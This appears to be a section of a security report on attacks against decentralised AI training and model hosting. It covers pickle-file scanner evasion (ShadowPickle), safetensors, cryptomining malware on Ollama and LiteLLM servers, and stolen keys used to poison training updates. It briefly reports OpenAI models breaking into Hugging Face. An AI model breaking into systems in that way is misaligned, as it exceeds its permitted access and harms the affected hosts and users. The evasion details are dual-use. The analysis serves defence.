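Malicious pickle files would be especially dangerous in a training network that exchanged updates in that format. In Covenant-72B, every peer downloaded up to 20 other peers' updates each round. If the software had loaded those updates without restrictions, one malicious file could have reached every machine in the run within about 20 minutes.

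### ShadowPickle and the scanners

Model-sharing sites scan uploaded files for malicious code. Some scanners look for functions known to be dangerous, while others accept only functions on an approved list. A third kind loads the file in an isolated environment and monitors what it does.

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) tested ten scanners. Its attacks split the harmful code between the model file and something else the victim has to install or download, so the file looks less suspicious by itself. The extra part was a package from PyPI in the first version, a separate file supplied with the model in the second, and an altered copy of a standard Python component in the third.

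The researchers made 1,000 malicious files of each type, then ran five scanners whose code is public on those files and on 3,000 popular models that were probably harmless.

| Scanner | PyPI package: caught | Separate file: caught | Altered component: caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
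| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The other five scanners were those used by Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. The researchers tested them by uploading a few examples. Four caught nothing in the basic tests. The fifth, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan, flagged the first two types but missed the altered component.

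Pradhan and colleagues overstate their results when they say that ShadowPickle evades ten scanners, because two of the ten, Fickling and ModelTracer, caught most or all of the files of every type. Six others missed all three types. A seventh missed the altered component completely, and an eighth, PyTorch's loader, caught only 39 of the 1,000 files with that component. It flagged those 39 for an unrelated reason, and after a small adjustment it caught none.

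Fickling detected every malicious model, but this isn't very useful because it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, Fickling would raise about 945 alarms for every 1,000 files, and only one would be correct. ModelTracer caught 89% of the malicious files and raised no false alarms. It loads each model in isolation and monitors the model's requests to the operating system, which takes more computing power than reading the file. It missed some code that only read and displayed information.

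The researchers also say the attacks got past four model-sharing sites. Only Hugging Face scanned the files. GitHub and ModelScope had no scanner for model files, and OpenCSG's scanner didn't process the upload.

PickleScan and ModelScan did much better on malicious models that people had actually uploaded to Hugging Face. Each caught 84 of the 85 files found there in an earlier project, while ModelTracer caught 63. A site would therefore do better to combine different types of scanner than to replace the older ones. These results may overstate how well the older scanners work, because the collection contains only malicious files that someone had already detected.

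### Which defences held

PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has a restricted loader that reads pickle files but allows only approved functions. It is on by default and stopped every file of the first two types, so those attacks work only if the victim switches it off. In an earlier study cited by Pradhan and colleagues, the loader rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face because they used functions outside its list. People who regularly have to turn it off for harmless models may also do so for a malicious one.

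The altered component got through because the loader checked the component's name but not whether someone had replaced it. Pradhan and colleagues added a check that standard components come from Python's own installation. The loader then caught all 3,000 malicious files, with no increase in false alarms. The result is promising, but the researchers designed the check for their own attack and didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it.

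A victim of the altered-component attack must first install the attacker's package, which could do the damage itself. The main advantage of splitting the attack is that each part looks less dangerous alone. Only 31 of the 3,000 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face came with the usual file listing packages to install, so a request to install an unfamiliar package just to load a model should make people suspicious.

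### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The description might specify a table with two rows and three columns of 16-bit numbers, stored in the first 12 bytes of the data. The loader copies those bytes into a table of that shape. The format has no instructions for naming or calling a Python function.

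This is safer than scanning pickle files, because nobody has to recognise every possible attack. It also suits training updates, which are only numbers. A bug in the loader could still let a malformed file do harm, but such bugs are much rarer than pickle files, which run instructions by design.

Safetensors doesn't check whether the numbers in a file are harmful, so a file could still contain a backdoor or the altered numbers used in the "deadlock" attack. The format also doesn't prove who made the file. The user needs a signature or hash from a source they trust to check that.

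Some models also come with their own Python code because standard software doesn't support their design. If the user agrees to run it, that code can do anything a malicious pickle file could, even if the weights are in a safe format.

### Malware on model servers

Attackers can also break into a machine that is already serving a model. The security company Akamai ran a decoy server to attract attacks on Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own computer. Attackers sent the server requests to try to install a program that mined the cryptocurrency Monero and let them run commands remotely.

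The malware limited the miner to half of the computer's main processor, disguised it as part of the operating system, and restarted it within 15 minutes if it stopped. Large models mostly run on graphics cards, so an owner might notice little besides a higher electricity bill.

The malware communicated through a peer-to-peer network, so defenders had no single server to block. Akamai recommends blocking certain kinds of outgoing traffic and watching for unexpected connections. This could be hard for participants in decentralised training or inference, because their computers are supposed to exchange data with strangers, often in ways similar to the malware's.

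Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins in August 2026. One was on a gateway, a server running LiteLLM. The attackers probably got in from the internet through flaws in the gateway. They copied passwords and the keys used to pay for models, then used a stolen password to read the gateway's database, which contained more keys. They also removed other criminals' miners and prepared the machine to run their own.

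The other two systems were RAGFlow, which lets a model answer questions from an organisation's documents, and Kestra, which runs automated tasks.

| System | What attackers took | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama decoy server | processor time for mining | added disguised programs and a task to restart them |
| LiteLLM | model providers' keys, passwords, database records and processor time | added a login key and scheduled tasks so they could return |
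| RAGFlow | any provider keys that users entered after the break-in | altered the program's startup code |
| Kestra | secrets belonging to other programs, and processor time | installed a miner |

The stolen keys let attackers use models at the victim's expense or sell that access. Microsoft recommends giving each team its own key with a spending limit. It also advises replacing every key that a compromised gateway held, because the stolen keys still work after the miner is removed.

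The security company Wiz ran decoy servers for 90 days and saw sustained attacks on LiteLLM and many other AI programs, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). Decoys show that attackers are searching for servers that run these programs, but not how many real owners they have stolen from.

Resellers of model access face similar risks. Most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues found used the same family of relay software, so a single serious flaw in it could expose the customers of many resellers. Those customers would have little way of knowing whether their reseller had installed a fix.

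### Whether malware has changed a model's weights

None of these accounts mentions malware changing a model's weights. This is only weak evidence that attackers leave weights alone, because they had little opportunity to change them in most of these systems. A LiteLLM gateway usually forwards requests to models stored elsewhere, and the Ollama server was a decoy. The Bittensor package targeted wallets.

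On a real Ollama server, the attackers could probably have replaced the model, since their commands ran with the same permissions as Ollama. Attackers could also redirect a gateway's requests to a different model, which would change what customers receive without altering any weights. Microsoft reports that attackers read the LiteLLM gateway's records of models, but does not report that they redirected requests.

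Criminals may have better ways to make money than altering models. A cryptocurrency miner starts earning as soon as it runs, and a thief can sell stolen tokens the same day. An altered model makes money only if someone uses it in a way that benefits the attacker. A competitor or a government might still think altering a model is worth the effort, and would have good reason to keep it secret.

Owners can easily check a finished model if they have a trustworthy hash of the original, but a model in training has no fixed original to hash. Peers that are supposed to hold identical copies can compare them, though this is harder in a system like Pluralis-8B, where honest copies drift apart.

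An attacker who altered a popular model at its source could reach far more people than one who broke into individual servers. Hugging Face hosts more than 2.5 million models, and many projects get both their starting model and the packages' instructions from it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. Keeping hashes of important models elsewhere would let users detect a change even if an attacker controlled the host.

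### From a stolen identity to a corrupted update

Malware can also damage a model indirectly, by giving an attacker control of an honest participant's identity. A signature on an update proves that someone used the right key, but not that the key's owner sent it.

The Bittensor attacker may have collected identities from people who lost no tokens. Opentensor said that people who hadn't staked, delegated or transferred tokens were unlikely to be affected. This was reasonable advice about money, but the altered code also sent the attacker the hotkey whenever a program read it. A miner who never used the coldkey could have kept all their TAO and still lost control of their identity. Neither Manifold nor The Block reports that the attacker used a stolen hotkey to interfere with anyone's AI work.

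In a system like Gauntlet, a thief who stole an established peer's key would inherit its high rating and could send a poisoned update straight away. The thief would also need access to the online storage where the peer uploads its updates, which malware on the same machine could probably provide. The real owner might notice conflicting uploads or a fall in pay, but the poisoned update could already have been added to the model by then.

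A stolen validator hotkey could do more harm, because an attacker could use it to give miners false scores. Gauntlet's leading validator also chose which miners' updates to use. Manifold reports that large validators were among the victims on 2 July.

An attacker also needs fewer accounts to defeat robust aggregation by stealing identities than by creating new ones. If a group has 20 honest participants, an attacker needs 21 new accounts to outnumber them, but taking over 11 existing accounts is enough because only nine honest ones remain. Entry fees and hardware tests don't help, since the victims have already paid the fees and passed the tests.

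Pluralis ties each machine's key to a Hugging Face account, so someone who stole the account might be able to enrol another machine in the owner's name. Pluralis also checks participants' software, which would make it harder to run an altered training program on that machine. But malware that arrived after the check could still interfere with the work of an honest participant's machine, unless the system repeated the check during training.

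A participant who discovers that their key was stolen can switch to a new one, but may lose the rating attached to the old key. This gives honest participants a reason to delay reporting a suspected break-in. A network could let them move their rating by signing a request with a separate key, such as Bittensor's coldkey. That would protect someone who had only a hotkey stolen, but the victims of the 2024 theft had their coldkeys stolen too.
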